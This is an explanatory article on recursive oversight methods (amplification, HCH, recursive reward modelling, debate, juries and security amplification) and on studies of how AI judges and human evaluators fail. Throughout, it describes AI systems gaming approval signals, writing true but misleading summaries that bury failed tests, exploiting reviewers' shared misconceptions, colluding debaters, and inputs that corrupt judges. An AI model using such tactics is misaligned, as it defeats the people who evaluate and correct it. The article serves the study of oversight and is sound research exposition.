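# Recursive oversight and the manipulation of human evaluators

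## How evaluators are checked by further evaluators

Recursive oversight is a family of methods for supervising AI systems in which the evaluators have assistants or evaluators of their own. It is part of scalable oversight, which Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. The usual layout is a tree. A judge, meaning the person or model whose verdict counts at a given point, relies on smaller judgments from the level below, which rest on still smaller ones, down to leaf questions that someone answers directly. The proposals all include human judgment but differ mainly in where it enters the tree. The choice matters because people make mistakes, and a capable system can learn which mistakes they make.

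### Approval and correctness

Developers rely on human judgment because no program can score the result of most useful tasks. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method, people rate or compare a model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. Developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. People also select training data, audit finished systems and monitor them in use. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue in *AI alignment is a human problem* that human judgment is a critical component of every stage of alignment training. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement".

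Strictly speaking, such training rewards approval. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) warned early on that although user satisfaction may be a fair proxy for long-term benefit to society, a system that maximises satisfaction ratings may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into rating it highly.

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* distinguishes R*, the reward that a correct evaluation would give, from R, the reward that fallible annotators actually give. Developers have no access to R*, so they train on R. The difference may do little harm while the model cannot predict it. But a model that understands human error well enough to predict R − R* can collect reward for wrong answers where annotators err. Anthropic compares such a model to a student who is more intelligent than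 the teacher and learns to write answers that earn high marks while knowing that they are flawed.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that users can't fix this just by giving low ratings to outputs that undermine their oversight. That would work only if users' preferences were a reliable guide to the quality of oversight, so someone would have to audit the approval signal against an independent measure. Recursive oversight instead tries to improve the signal with help from AI assistants that learned from it. Developers start with the imperfect signal R, use these assistants to help build a signal R′ that is meant to be better, and repeat the process for R″ and beyond. Whether R′ is actually better than R depends on which errors the judges make.

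### Tired, mistaken or misled

Suppose a company wants to release a new AI model. An existing AI system has written a 300-page safety report concluding that the new model is very unlikely to be pursuing hidden goals, and a human reviewer must accept or reject the report. Companies may soon face this situation. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a later stage of automated research in which AI agents increasingly assemble such assessments, while people evaluate the results much as a funding body evaluates the work it has funded.

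A tired reviewer might miss a contradiction between a table and the text beside it. This is a random error, a mistake that a second, independent attempt at the same question would probably not repeat. A colleague would likely notice the contradiction, and so might the same reviewer the next morning.

Now suppose the reviewer is rested but shares a common misconception. The report cites twelve tests that all point towards safety. All twelve depend on the new model being unable to tell a test from real use, and all become unreliable if it can. The reviewer nevertheless counts them as independent evidence. This is a systematic error, meaning a mistake that a judge, or most judges, would make every time on the same question. Bowkis and colleagues identify weighing correlated evidence as a task where human judgment is flawed in a consistent direction and no clear criterion exists to correct it.

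An evaluator's error is systematic if repeating the evaluation independently would not correct it, whatever its psychological cause. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots as sources of systematic error. For example, tiredness produces a systematic error if every reviewer's attention flags after 200 pages and they all miss a faulty table on page 212.

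In a third version, the reviewer has no time for 300 pages and reads a four-page summary that the AI system also wrote. Every sentence in the summary is true, but the reassuring results come first, and the one test that the new model failed appears near the end as a remark about the limits of the test equipment. The reviewer approves the model. This is manipulation, which means influencing a judge's verdict by methods that work whether or not the verdict is correct. The same ordering and euphemism would have secured approval for a dangerous model. An attack is an input that reliably makes a judge err or stop cooperating.

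The definition does not require an intent to deceive. Bowkis and colleagues exclude AI agents that scheme against their developers from their analysis but still expect misleading reports, because training on human feedback favours whatever looks correct to human judges. The errors that survive this training are mostly those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Optimisation can therefore turn an existing systematic error in evaluation into an opportunity for manipulation. The misconception about the twelve tests might have done little damage if their author had been indifferent to approval, but a system that gains approval by adding correlated tests will produce more of them.

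Manipulation is harder to identify when the conclusion is true. Suppose the new model really is safe, and the AI system persuades the reviewer of this with a vivid, well-ordered argument. To decide whether the system manipulated the reviewer, one has to imagine that the model was dangerous and the system argued just as hard that it was safe. If the argument sent the reviewer to the raw test logs, and the reviewer read them, then the persuasion depended on logs that would have looked different for a dangerous model, so it was not manipulation, however vivid the prose. If a confident tone or a hint that everyone else had already signed off persuaded the reviewer, the system manipulated the reviewer even though the verdict was correct, because the same tactic would have worked for the false conclusion.

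Real arguments mix legitimate persuasion with manipulation, so the distinction is a matter of degree and depends on how much better the same means would work for a true conclusion than for a false one. Trust in a good track record is hard to classify under this definition. A reviewer who defers to a reliable expert would also have deferred on the one occasion when the expert was wrong, but the expert earned the record by being right, so to that extent the deference does track the truth. An AI system's record is weaker evidence if it records only past approval.

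To measure manipulation, researchers have to test judges on false conclusions argued as skillfully as true ones. Counting correct verdicts is not enough, because a judge who responds only to confidence will score well whenever the confident side happens to be right.

### Amplification and HCH

The three basic designs for an oversight tree all date from 2018, when no dialogue system came near human performance, and were largely plans for models that did not yet exist. One of them, amplification, makes a judge more capable by letting it delegate subquestions to copies of itself or to AI assistants. In Christiano and colleagues' version, a human expert H receives a question Q that is too hard to answer alone. The expert thinks of a useful subquestion, puts it to the current AI model X and reads the answer. After repeating this a fixed number of times, the expert writes an answer to Q. Christiano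 and colleagues call the combination of the expert and the copies of X Amplify^H(X).

OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) uses the defence of a computer network to illustrate how a task is split. A person who could not manage the whole task can still divide it into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and the ways those attacks might interact. After enough divisions, the remaining pieces are tiny, such as judging whether a line in a log file looks suspicious. The scheme needs a human who can both divide a task sensibly and handle its smallest pieces.

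At the start of training, X answers at random and the expert does all the work. X learns to copy the expert's simplest answers. The expert can then use X's help to answer slightly harder questions, X learns to copy those answers, and the cycle repeats. At each stage, X is trained to match the expert and X working together, who are slightly more capable than X alone. In this copying step, called distillation, developers train a single model to give directly the answers that the whole tree would have given. They then use that model and discard the tree, so any error or manipulation that the tree let through can become part of the model's ordinary behaviour.

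Amplification aims at HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", an ideal end point that nobody can build. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, first published in 2016, Paul Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano (2018), imagines a man called Hugh with a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can thus consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, without end. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes the result as a massive tree of humans who consult each other, and notes that training would reach it only with infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite time.

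The recursion has to stop, but it never will if Hugh passes every question unchanged to a copy of himself, and no copy will do any work. A commenter on the post sketched a strategy that does end, because the questions get smaller at each step. Hugh receives a mathematical conjecture that he cannot prove but could prove from lemmas A, B and C, so he gives each lemma to a copy. The copy with lemma A cannot prove it either, and divides it into Aa, Ab and Ac. The copy with Aa sees a proof and writes it down, and the answers are then passed back up to Hugh.

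Estimates of how much such a tree could achieve are guesses. Another commenter proposed ten levels, with ten queries and one day of thought for each person, or about 1.1 billion working days in total. paulfchristiano guessed that this was roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, at least with some extra machinery for passing information around, and added that most people were less optimistic. The commenter was understandably doubtful, since no one in the tree has more than a day, which is too short to become fluent even in calculus.

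HCH has a human at every point, so someone could be manipulated at any point and pass the result upward. The same commenter imagined an answer that "brainwashes" whoever reads it into returning the same answer. If every Hugh in the tree returned it, each would be responding as the definition of HCH requires, so the definition alone does not exclude it. paulfchristiano agreed that HCH has a whole class of solutions when the chains of questions never end, and that someone must rule out the bad ones. If the chains do end, the purely circular version is impossible, because some Hugh has to produce the harmful answer without having read it first, though he could still do so by mistake. Hubinger also considers it a valid concern that people in the tree might carry out a harmful policy, by accident or on purpose.

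For the safety report, the reviewer would give each chapter to a copy, and each copy would pass single tables and claims to further copies. Using fresh copies that each read only a page avoids much of the tiredness. The misconception about correlated tests remains, since every copy shares it. Whether the summary still misleads depends largely on whether a small enough fragment can mislead the copy who reads it, a problem that a separate proposal, security amplification, addresses. The version of amplification a developer could actually run also differs from HCH in who is exposed to manipulation. The human is at the top and the copies below are AI models, so everything the human reads from them is machine-written.

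### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes a training scheme based on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. A user first trains an agent, A₁, by giving feedback from which a reward model learns. When the user trains the next agent, A₂, on a harder task, A₁ helps with the evaluation. In general, agent Aₖ₋₁ helps the user evaluate Aₖ. The earlier agent may summarise long material, solve a subproblem that the user has separated out, or interpret what happens inside the new agent.

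Leike and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Reading whole novels to rate them would be slow and expensive, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Each of these jobs is simpler than writing a novel, and the user can train an assistant for each by the same method. They also compare the scheme to a company in which every manager only has to evaluate the people directly below. The user teaches the employees their jobs, teaches the managers to evaluate and instructs the chief executive.

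The human works at the top level with help from assistants, and does a smaller share of the evaluation as each new level is added. Leike and colleagues expect users to leave more of the details to automated systems as they come to trust them. It is hard to trust these systems the right amount, and one of AISI's research questions is whether people tend to ignore an assistant's help or follow it slavishly.

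In the running example, A₂ writes the safety report and A₁ summarises it for the reviewer. The summary is meant to protect the reviewer, but it can mislead them even if A₁ is not malicious. A₁ learned to summarise from the reviewer's approval, so it may have learned which summaries the reviewer likes. The reviewer is therefore exposed to manipulation twice, first when training A₁ and again when reading its summaries.

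The user may also leave out a part when dividing up the evaluation, such as checking whether the tests share an assumption. The reward then does not depend on that part, so A₂ may optimise it in an arbitrary direction. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose the division while another criticises it for what it leaves out, an early form of the trained critic. They leave open whether the mistakes of Aₖ₋₁ cause larger mistakes in Aₖ. If each level reduces the errors of the one before, the argument for safety resembles a proof by induction, in which the first agent is sound and each sound agent helps to train a sound successor. If errors grow from level to level, even slightly, the induction fails and adding levels makes the result worse.

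### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a zero-sum game in which two AI systems debate before a human judge. Both systems see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements. The judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Each system chooses its own answer, and both may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood.

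"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two debaters, Alice and Bob, answering a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. The debaters never discuss beaches, temperatures or many other considerations. The full tree of possible arguments is too large to show to anyone, so the debate follows one path through it, and each debater has a reason to steer towards the other's weakest point.

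In amplification, the human reads an answer to every subquestion, and in training each answer comes from an independent copy of the model. In debate, the human judges a single contested point, the leaf where the debate's path ends, and hears about it from two parties with a stake in the verdict. Debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

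If two systems debate the safety report, the reviewer does not need to read most of its 300 pages. One system defends the report and the other points to the table on page 212, so fatigue is less of a problem. Misconceptions are harder to overcome, because people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. Irving and colleagues worry about a debater who opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes. The opponent has one line of argument to correct it, and that line may depend on premises that both debaters accept and the judge does not.

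Manipulation is the more obvious danger, since both systems train specifically to convince this person. Irving and colleagues concede that this "sounds dangerous". They chose rivalry over rewarding both debaters whenever both are honest, because no one can define honesty in advance and the two could collude on a consistent set of lies. If one debater tries to manipulate the judge, the opponent can expose it, and short statements leave little room for a manipulation to take hold before the opponent replies. They hope that being convincing will then mean revealing subtle arguments and counterarguments "rather than misleading salesmanship". The misleading summary would then fail, provided the opponent notices the buried test result and the reviewer understands why it matters.

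### Models in the human's place

To save human time, all three proposals train models to stand in for the person. Christiano and colleagues train a model H′ to imitate how the expert chooses subquestions and combines the answers. In recursive reward modelling, a reward model stands in for the user, and Irving and colleagues expect a predictor of human verdicts to decide most debates. Developers have since gone further by replacing part of the human feedback itself with feedback from AI models. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, this shift weakens the idea that people can keep providing reliable correction.

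A stand-in that imitates its human faithfully also copies the human's systematic errors, and it has weaknesses of its own. Leike and colleagues point out that a reward model may be vulnerable to adversarial inputs, which an agent could discover during training and use to obtain a higher reward than the user intended. In the running example, a report might then be accepted because of odd wording that would not sway the human reviewer, and if the reviewer sees only the score, nobody could notice the mistake.

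## Panels of judges and shared errors

A company that doubts its reviewer's verdict on the safety report can give the same 300 pages to three reviewers and follow the majority. This is the simplest protection, since it changes only the number of judges. It works well against mistakes caused by tiredness or bad luck, but it is much weaker against a misconception that all three reviewers share, and useless against a summary that would mislead every one of them.

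### Reliability amplification

Reliability amplification combines judges who sometimes fail at random into a group that fails less often. Paul Christiano proposed it in 2016 because amplification can make failure more likely. If ten copies of a model work on a task, each with a 1% chance of failing, and a single failure spoils the joint answer, the group fails 9.6% of the time. Further rounds of amplification compound the risk, so even a tiny failure rate can grow towards 100%.

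Engineers who need a dependable computation can run it three times and take the majority result. Christiano's version uses three agents, which talk for a while and then each propose an action. Each agent votes for every proposal it approves of, and the group picks at random among the proposals with the most votes. If each agent fails independently with probability 1%, the chance that two or more fail is about 0.03%. The chance that exactly one fails is about 3%, so the group's failure rate depends mainly on whether the two sound agents can recognise each other's proposals as good. If they can't, the group is picking one of three proposals at random, and its failure rate returns to about 1%.

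Voting on actions is harder than voting on the result of a sum, because a task can have many acceptable answers. In Christiano's example there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each agent picks among them at random. Two sound agents will rarely pick the same answer, so unless they can recognise good answers they did not think of, no vote gets the failure rate below 1%. In a long project, three sound plans may each start with a different step, and choosing a step makes the group depend on the one agent who knows how to continue. The agents also have to be about equally able, because a failed agent that is much cleverer than its colleagues can get the group to choose whichever of their proposals has a flaw they have not seen.

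Discussion and voting take time that the agents would otherwise spend on the task. Reliability amplification therefore reduces capability somewhat, while ordinary amplification reduces reliability somewhat, and Christiano hoped that alternating the two would improve both overall. This works easily if voting squares the failure rate and amplification only multiplies it by a constant, because squaring more than offsets the increase when the initial rate is small enough. Christiano expected voting to achieve less in practice, perhaps only dividing the rate by a constant. In that case, the outcome depends on how much each step gains and loses.

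### Three-judge majorities

Suppose three judges vote on a question with two possible answers, and each errs independently with probability e. The majority is wrong if exactly two judges err, which has probability 3e²(1 − e), or if all three do, which has probability e³. The sum is 3e² − 2e³, so if each judge has an error rate of 10%, the majority has an error rate of 2.8%.

A tree can repeat this step. Three panels of three judges each return a verdict, and the majority of those verdicts decides the outcome. Putting 2.8% into the formula gives an error rate of about 0.23%. A single majority vote among the same nine judges would have a lower error rate, 0.09%, because five of them would have to err. In the layered version, four errors are enough if two fall in each of two panels.

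When judges are wrong more than 50% of the time, the formula gives the panel a higher error rate than its individual members. Judges who are wrong 60% of the time form a panel that is wrong 64.8% of the time, and each further layer raises the error rate again.

An average error rate may not be enough to tell which of these cases applies. A reviewer who misjudges a tenth of all reports may have a 10% chance of error on every report, or may always misjudge one kind of report that makes up a tenth of the total. Voting reduces errors in the first case, but does nothing in the second if the other two reviewers share the same blind spot. Real judges probably make errors of both kinds. The last column of the table assumes that every judge errs on the same 2% of questions and has a 10% chance of a random error on each of the others. The total error rate is then 0.02 + 0.98e, where e is the error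 rate on those other questions and shrinks from layer to layer.

| Layers of voting | Judgments per question | Random errors, 10% | Random errors, 60% | 10% random errors plus 2% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 60% | 11.8% |
| 1 | 3 | 2.8% | 64.8% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 9 | 0.23% | 71.6% | 2.23% |
| 3 | 27 | 0.0016% | 80.3% | 2.002% |

Adding layers never brings the last column below 2%. After two layers, shared errors already make up about nine tenths of the remaining mistakes, so the 18 extra judgments in the third layer barely reduce the total. This is why *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* treats systematic error separately from noise in human answers, which averages out with enough samples.

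### The Condorcet jury theorem

The three-judge formula is a special case of a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. As *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) states it, M judges answer a question with two options, and each is independently right with probability p, which is greater than one half. The majority is then right with probability

P = Σ C(M, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴹ⁻ᵏ,

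where the sum runs over every number k of correct votes that makes a majority, and C(M, k) counts the ways to choose k judges out of M. As M grows, P approaches 1.

The theorem assumes that each judge is better than chance and that the judges err independently, meaning that one judge's error makes another's no more or less likely. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) argues that anyone who bases a safety claim for a group of AI judges on the theorem must address the independence assumption and measure how correlated the judges' errors are.

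According to *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026), some theorists have gone further and argued that the two premises cannot both hold. The safety report illustrates the problem. Across a hundred reports, careful reviewers may be right far more often than not, but their errors will cluster on the few deceptive reports and so will not be independent. On any one report, the reviewers may differ only by luck, which would make their errors independent, but nothing guarantees that they are better than chance on that report.

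An attack violates the independence premise because every judge on the panel reads the same input. Christiano imagines a clever argument that persuades one copy of a person to sabotage the group's work. Showing the argument to ten copies does not help, because it persuades all ten. In the formula, e is close to 1 on that question, so 3e² − 2e³ is too. Christiano therefore treats attacks as a separate problem, security amplification, with a different solution.

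*RoPoLL*, a theoretical study of panels of language-model judges, shows that a single corrupted judge can shift an ordinary average of scores by any amount. It proposes a more robust way of averaging that tolerates the corruption of up to half the panel, but this method can't help once most judges make the same mistake.

### How many votes a panel is worth

Researchers can measure how far the independence premise fails for AI judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 items from each of three datasets. On the main dataset, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators counted as the correct answer.

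Kohli converts the average correlation between two judges' errors, φ, into a number of effective votes, k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges. Nine judges count as nine votes if φ is 0 and as one vote if φ is 1. The measured φ was 0.391, so the nine models count as about 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would count as only 1/φ, or about 2.6 votes.

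A panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been about 94% accurate. The actual panel was 72.0% accurate, and its best member was 71.8% accurate. On the other two datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, although fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy, even with access to the correct answers.

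Some of these shared errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli deliberately included many items on which the annotators disagreed. But this kind of difficulty explained only 7% of the shortfall on the main dataset, or 14% with a finer measure. Human panels did better, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. That comparison probably overstates the human advantage, because the annotators also defined the correct answers, so a misconception that most of them shared would have counted as correct.

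Small models give a similar result on an easier task. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 models with up to 14 billion parameters on 64,824 judgments of whether a solution was correct, given the reference answer. The best single judge, Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time. The best of the ten possible three-judge juries drawn from the top five judges scored 89.61%, so using three judges instead of one added 0.06 percentage points. Laddha and colleagues suggest that judges with complementary errors might do better, but choosing them requires knowing which judge will err on which item, which nobody knows in actual use.

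The judges did worse when they discussed their verdicts. Laddha and colleagues tested a protocol in which three judges gave verdicts, then criticised and revised them for up to five rounds. Every group scored below its own strongest member, by 0.7 to 3.3 points. The researchers suggest that a bare verdict of right or wrong gives the judges little to discuss, so a confident wrong verdict can spread.

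Voting does improve accuracy when judges fail on different items, even if the judges are all the same model. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government*, a single model classified speakers in recordings of city council meetings under three set-ups that gave it different examples and context. The set-ups were right 84.7%, 85.2% and 86.7% of the time, and between 24% and 30% of each one's errors were ones that neither of the others made. A majority vote among the three was right 87.7% of the time, one point above the best set-up. Three classifiers with the same accuracies but independent errors would have reached about 94%.

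### Errors that training has selected

In all these experiments, nobody had optimised the answers to get past the judges. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) examined a model trained on its own approval. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answered grade-school mathematics problems, judged its answers without seeing the correct ones, and trained to prefer those it had accepted. The answer format suppressed step-by-step reasoning, which kept accuracy low and left many errors to exploit. The acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94% during training, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%.

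Judges that had played no part in the training also accepted more wrong answers after it. Zhou showed the answers to models from two other families, and Llama's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 48% to 57% and Gemma's from 76% to 92%. A larger, 14-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 57% to 77%. The strictest possible panel, which accepted an answer only if Qwen, Llama and Gemma all did, let through 44% of wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards. The 55% came from the mildest of three training runs, and the average across all three was 65%. When Zhou used the strict panel itself as the training signal, the panel's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%.

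Zhou also proves that, under certain assumptions, no ordinary voting rule solves the problem. Suppose that each judge's chance of accepting an answer depends on how plausible it looks, and never falls as plausibility rises. Suppose also that an extra vote to accept can't turn acceptance into rejection, as is true of majority and unanimity rules. If training produces wrong answers so plausible that every judge is almost sure to accept them, the panel is almost sure to accept them too. A stricter rule only raises how plausible a wrong answer must look to be accepted.

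However, correlation explains only a small part of the strict panel's failure in the experiment. The three judges jointly accepted 581 wrong answers, and Zhou calculates that independent judges with the same acceptance rates would have accepted about 497. Most of the wrong acceptances came from training that had made each judge easy to fool. In Condorcet's terms, the judges lacked competence as well as independence, so a more varied panel with equally high acceptance rates would have done little better.

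Changing how the judge worked was far more effective than adding judges. A Qwen judge told to recompute the solution still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, but it accepted only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the one it was shown. A judge that actually works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false acceptance rate can't exceed its own error rate, which was 7% here.

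This remedy requires a judge who can solve the problem and an answer that is easy to compare. On programming problems, writing a solution first made the smallest judge slightly worse, because most of its solutions were wrong. A human supervising a stronger system will often be unable to solve the problem reliably either. The inflation also depends on how often the model is wrong before training. When the model could reason step by step and started with an accuracy of 76% to 88%, acceptance after training was only 9 to 13 percentage points above accuracy. With a Gemma model in place of Qwen, two of the five training runs showed no inflation.

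### Juries of people

Human errors may be more varied than those of models. *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (Voudouris, 2026) proposes debate-by-jury, in which several human judges oversee each debate, as a partial remedy for debaters who steer the argument towards a judge's blind spots. A debater who could win over a single judge by exploiting one weakness would instead need an argument that works on most of the jurors, and there may be no such argument if the jurors' weaknesses differ.

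Even jurors who make different errors can reach the wrong verdict. Suppose one of three reviewers of the safety report is a statistician who sees that the twelve reassuring tests all rest on the same assumption. If the other two miss this, the majority still approves the report. The jury reaches the right verdict only if most jurors are right on the question at hand, or if the others have a reason to defer to the one who is.

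Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with 507 people recruited online. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that few laypeople know well, such as mirror molecules and exascale computing. Each question offered one true and one false statement, so guessing would be right half the time. In the debates, two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. In the comparison condition, consultancy, a single copy argued for one statement, true or false, and the judge could question it. About half the participants began with a false general belief about the topic, such as that nobody has managed to build a reliable supersonic aircraft.

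| Procedure | Accuracy before | After debate or consultancy | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, single judge | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| Debate, single judge | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Debate, majority of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
| Debate, majority of three weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

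Single judges improved significantly after a debate, with 20.7% moving from the wrong answer to the right one and 4.3% moving the other way. Consultancy did not improve accuracy, yet the judges' average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Consultants were evidently about as persuasive for false statements as for true ones, which is a sign of manipulation. Accuracy was higher after debate, but 57.6% is still low for a question with two options. With 92 judges in this condition, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the result is compatible with guessing. The debates did clearly raise accuracy from below chance. When a further group read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic, 58.4% were right, which was also not significantly better than chance.

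Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three after the judging, from people who had read the same debate and answered alone. The theorem predicts that three independent people who are each right 57.6% of the time will be right 61.3% of the time by majority vote, which is close to the observed 62.5%. The groups' improvement during the debate was statistically significant, but with so few groups, their five-point lead over single judges could easily be chance. Weighting the votes by confidence gave the highest score. Confidence was informative, since judges who reported at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time.

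The human groups talked online for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Discussion did not improve their accuracy, but it raised their confidence from 66 to 71. The small gain after discussion with two AI models was not significant.

### Panels of AI judges after a debate

Among single AI judges, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. For the panels, Carro and colleagues instructed each model to hold either a true or a false general belief about the topic. They gave every panel a one-vote majority (two to one in panels of three, four to three in panels of seven), and in half the panels the majority held the false belief.

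In uniform panels, where every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, majority voting after the debate was right 53.8% of the time with three judges and 56.3% with seven. Neither the debate nor the larger panel made a significant difference. The experimenters had told most judges in half the panels to believe something false, so an average near 50% is unsurprising. The votes mostly matched what the majority had been told to believe. Three-judge panels were right 95.5% of the time when most members held the true belief and 12.1% when most held the false one.

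Discussion within uniform panels favoured the majority, whichever side it was on. Forcing three copies to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Without that requirement, 25.8% of outvoted judges with the true belief gave up a correct answer, while only 17.7% of those with the false belief switched to a correct one. Diverse panels, which used five models and gave each judge a different demographic persona, reversed this pattern. In panels of seven, discussion significantly raised the accuracy of diverse panels, from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of uniform panels fell from 50.9% to 48.1%.

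This is the best evidence so far that diversity protects a panel. However, the diverse panels differed from the uniform ones in both models and personas, so the cause of the improvement is unclear. Carro and colleagues also did not test simple voting in diverse panels, which would have been the closest match to Condorcet's theorem.

### When jurors share a bias

Voudouris also gives the main objection to debate-by-jury, which is that aggregation can amplify an error if jurors share a bias. Voting doesn't correct a mistake that every juror makes, and it worsens one that most jurors make because the minority who were right are outvoted. If each juror has a 60% chance of falling for a false argument, a jury of three is wrong 64.8% of the time and a jury of 101 about 98%, so on such questions the company would do better to pick one reviewer at random.

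The human groups in Carro and colleagues' experiment came close to this situation. When at least two of the three members started with the true general belief, the majority was right 83.3% of the time after the debate. When at least two started with the false belief, the majority was still wrong more often than not, although the debate raised its accuracy from 19.4% to 41.7%.

A developer could try to select jurors whose errors differ, or give more weight to confident jurors. Weighting by confidence helps only if jurors tend to be more confident when they are right. The human judges were, on average, but the AI judges with false beliefs were less confident when they answered correctly. Selecting jurors for different errors requires data on where people go wrong, and data from ordinary questions may not be enough. Carro and colleagues assigned their debaters the topic and the side, so their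 results describe average performance. They did not test whether jurors' errors still differ when a debater can choose the questions that most people get wrong.

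## Splitting a question into parts too small to carry manipulation

A panel can't stop an attack when all its members read the same input. Security amplification, which Christiano also proposed, aims to make a group of vulnerable judges harder to attack than any of its members. It shows each judge only a small part of the input, on the theory that a small enough part can't contain an attack.

### Christiano's four premises

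Christiano considers a judge who communicates only by text and normally cooperates with the person asking. The judge is honest, volunteers useful information and follows instructions, behaviour that he calls corrigible. An attack on such a judge might be a misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat. The case for security amplification has four premises:

- Attacks have a minimum complexity. The simplest input that corrupts a judge has complexity kᴬ.
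- Hard questions split into simpler ones. A group can break any question above some level k⁰ into parts that are each less complex than the whole.
- The simplest questions are safe, which requires k⁰ to be lower than kᴬ.
- A group of cooperative members is itself cooperative.

Suppose all four hold, and someone sends the group an input complex enough to contain an attack. The group splits the input and keeps splitting the parts until each is less complex than kᴬ. No member reads anything that could corrupt them, so the simplest attack on the group must be more complex than the simplest attack on one person. Christiano hoped to repeat the step by building groups out of groups, until any attack would be too complex for anyone to produce.

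### Complexity in bits

To define complexity, Christiano asks how likely a question would be to come up by chance. Imagine asking him for a random question. He might type random characters, ask about an event in his life, or sort all possible questions into categories and flip coins to choose among them. He considers every method of this kind that isn't actively malicious and picks one at random. µ(Q) is the probability that this process produces the question Q, and the complexity of Q is

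k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

A question that a random process produces once in 1,024 draws has a complexity of 10 bits, and each further bit halves the probability. "What time is it?" is simple, while a four-page summary that buries a failed test is extremely complex because the process would almost never produce it.

Christiano gives half the total weight to drawing a random question, imagining someone answering it, and picking one of the subquestions that arise. Subquestions that arise often are probable, so they count as simple. For example, "When did X happen?" could come up while someone works out whether X was a cause of the Great Depression, or whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu.

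This makes it possible to work out when a subquestion Q′ is simpler than its parent Q. Suppose that every question has N subquestions, and that Q₁, Q₂ and so on are all the questions that lead to Q′. The process uses the subquestion method half the time, draws one of these parents with probability Σ µ(Qᵢ), and then picks Q′ from the N subquestions with probability 1/N. Other methods can only add to the total, so

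µ(Q′) ≥ Σ µ(Qᵢ) / 2N.

Q′ is simpler than Q if µ(Q′) is greater than µ(Q). The inequality guarantees this as long as Q accounts for less than 1/(2N) of the combined probability of all the parents. If each question has 16 parts, 2N is 32, so someone who sees only the subquestion must have less than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing which question it came from. Since 32 is 2⁵, the subquestion must leave out about 5 bits of information about its parent. Four of these offset the choice among 16 parts, and the fifth offsets the half of the time the process spends on other methods.

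A subquestion shared by 1,024 equally likely parents is at least 5 bits simpler than those parents. If it has only one possible parent, the inequality doesn't guarantee that it is any simpler. A reviewer hides very little by pasting a paragraph of the safety report into a subquestion and asking whether it is sound, because the paragraph reveals its source. The premise therefore depends on finding subquestions general enough to come up in many contexts.

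Christiano was sure this was not the right definition of complexity and expected someone to find a better one. He also thought the inequality was too pessimistic, because a subquestion may be simple for reasons unrelated to its parents.

### A hundred million safe questions

A company could test whether simple questions are safe. Christiano calculates that one person who generates a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 a year, and ten people produce 2 million. He guesses that people trying to find attacks would succeed 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. A year's work by ten people would then be equivalent to testing between 20 million and 2 billion random questions.

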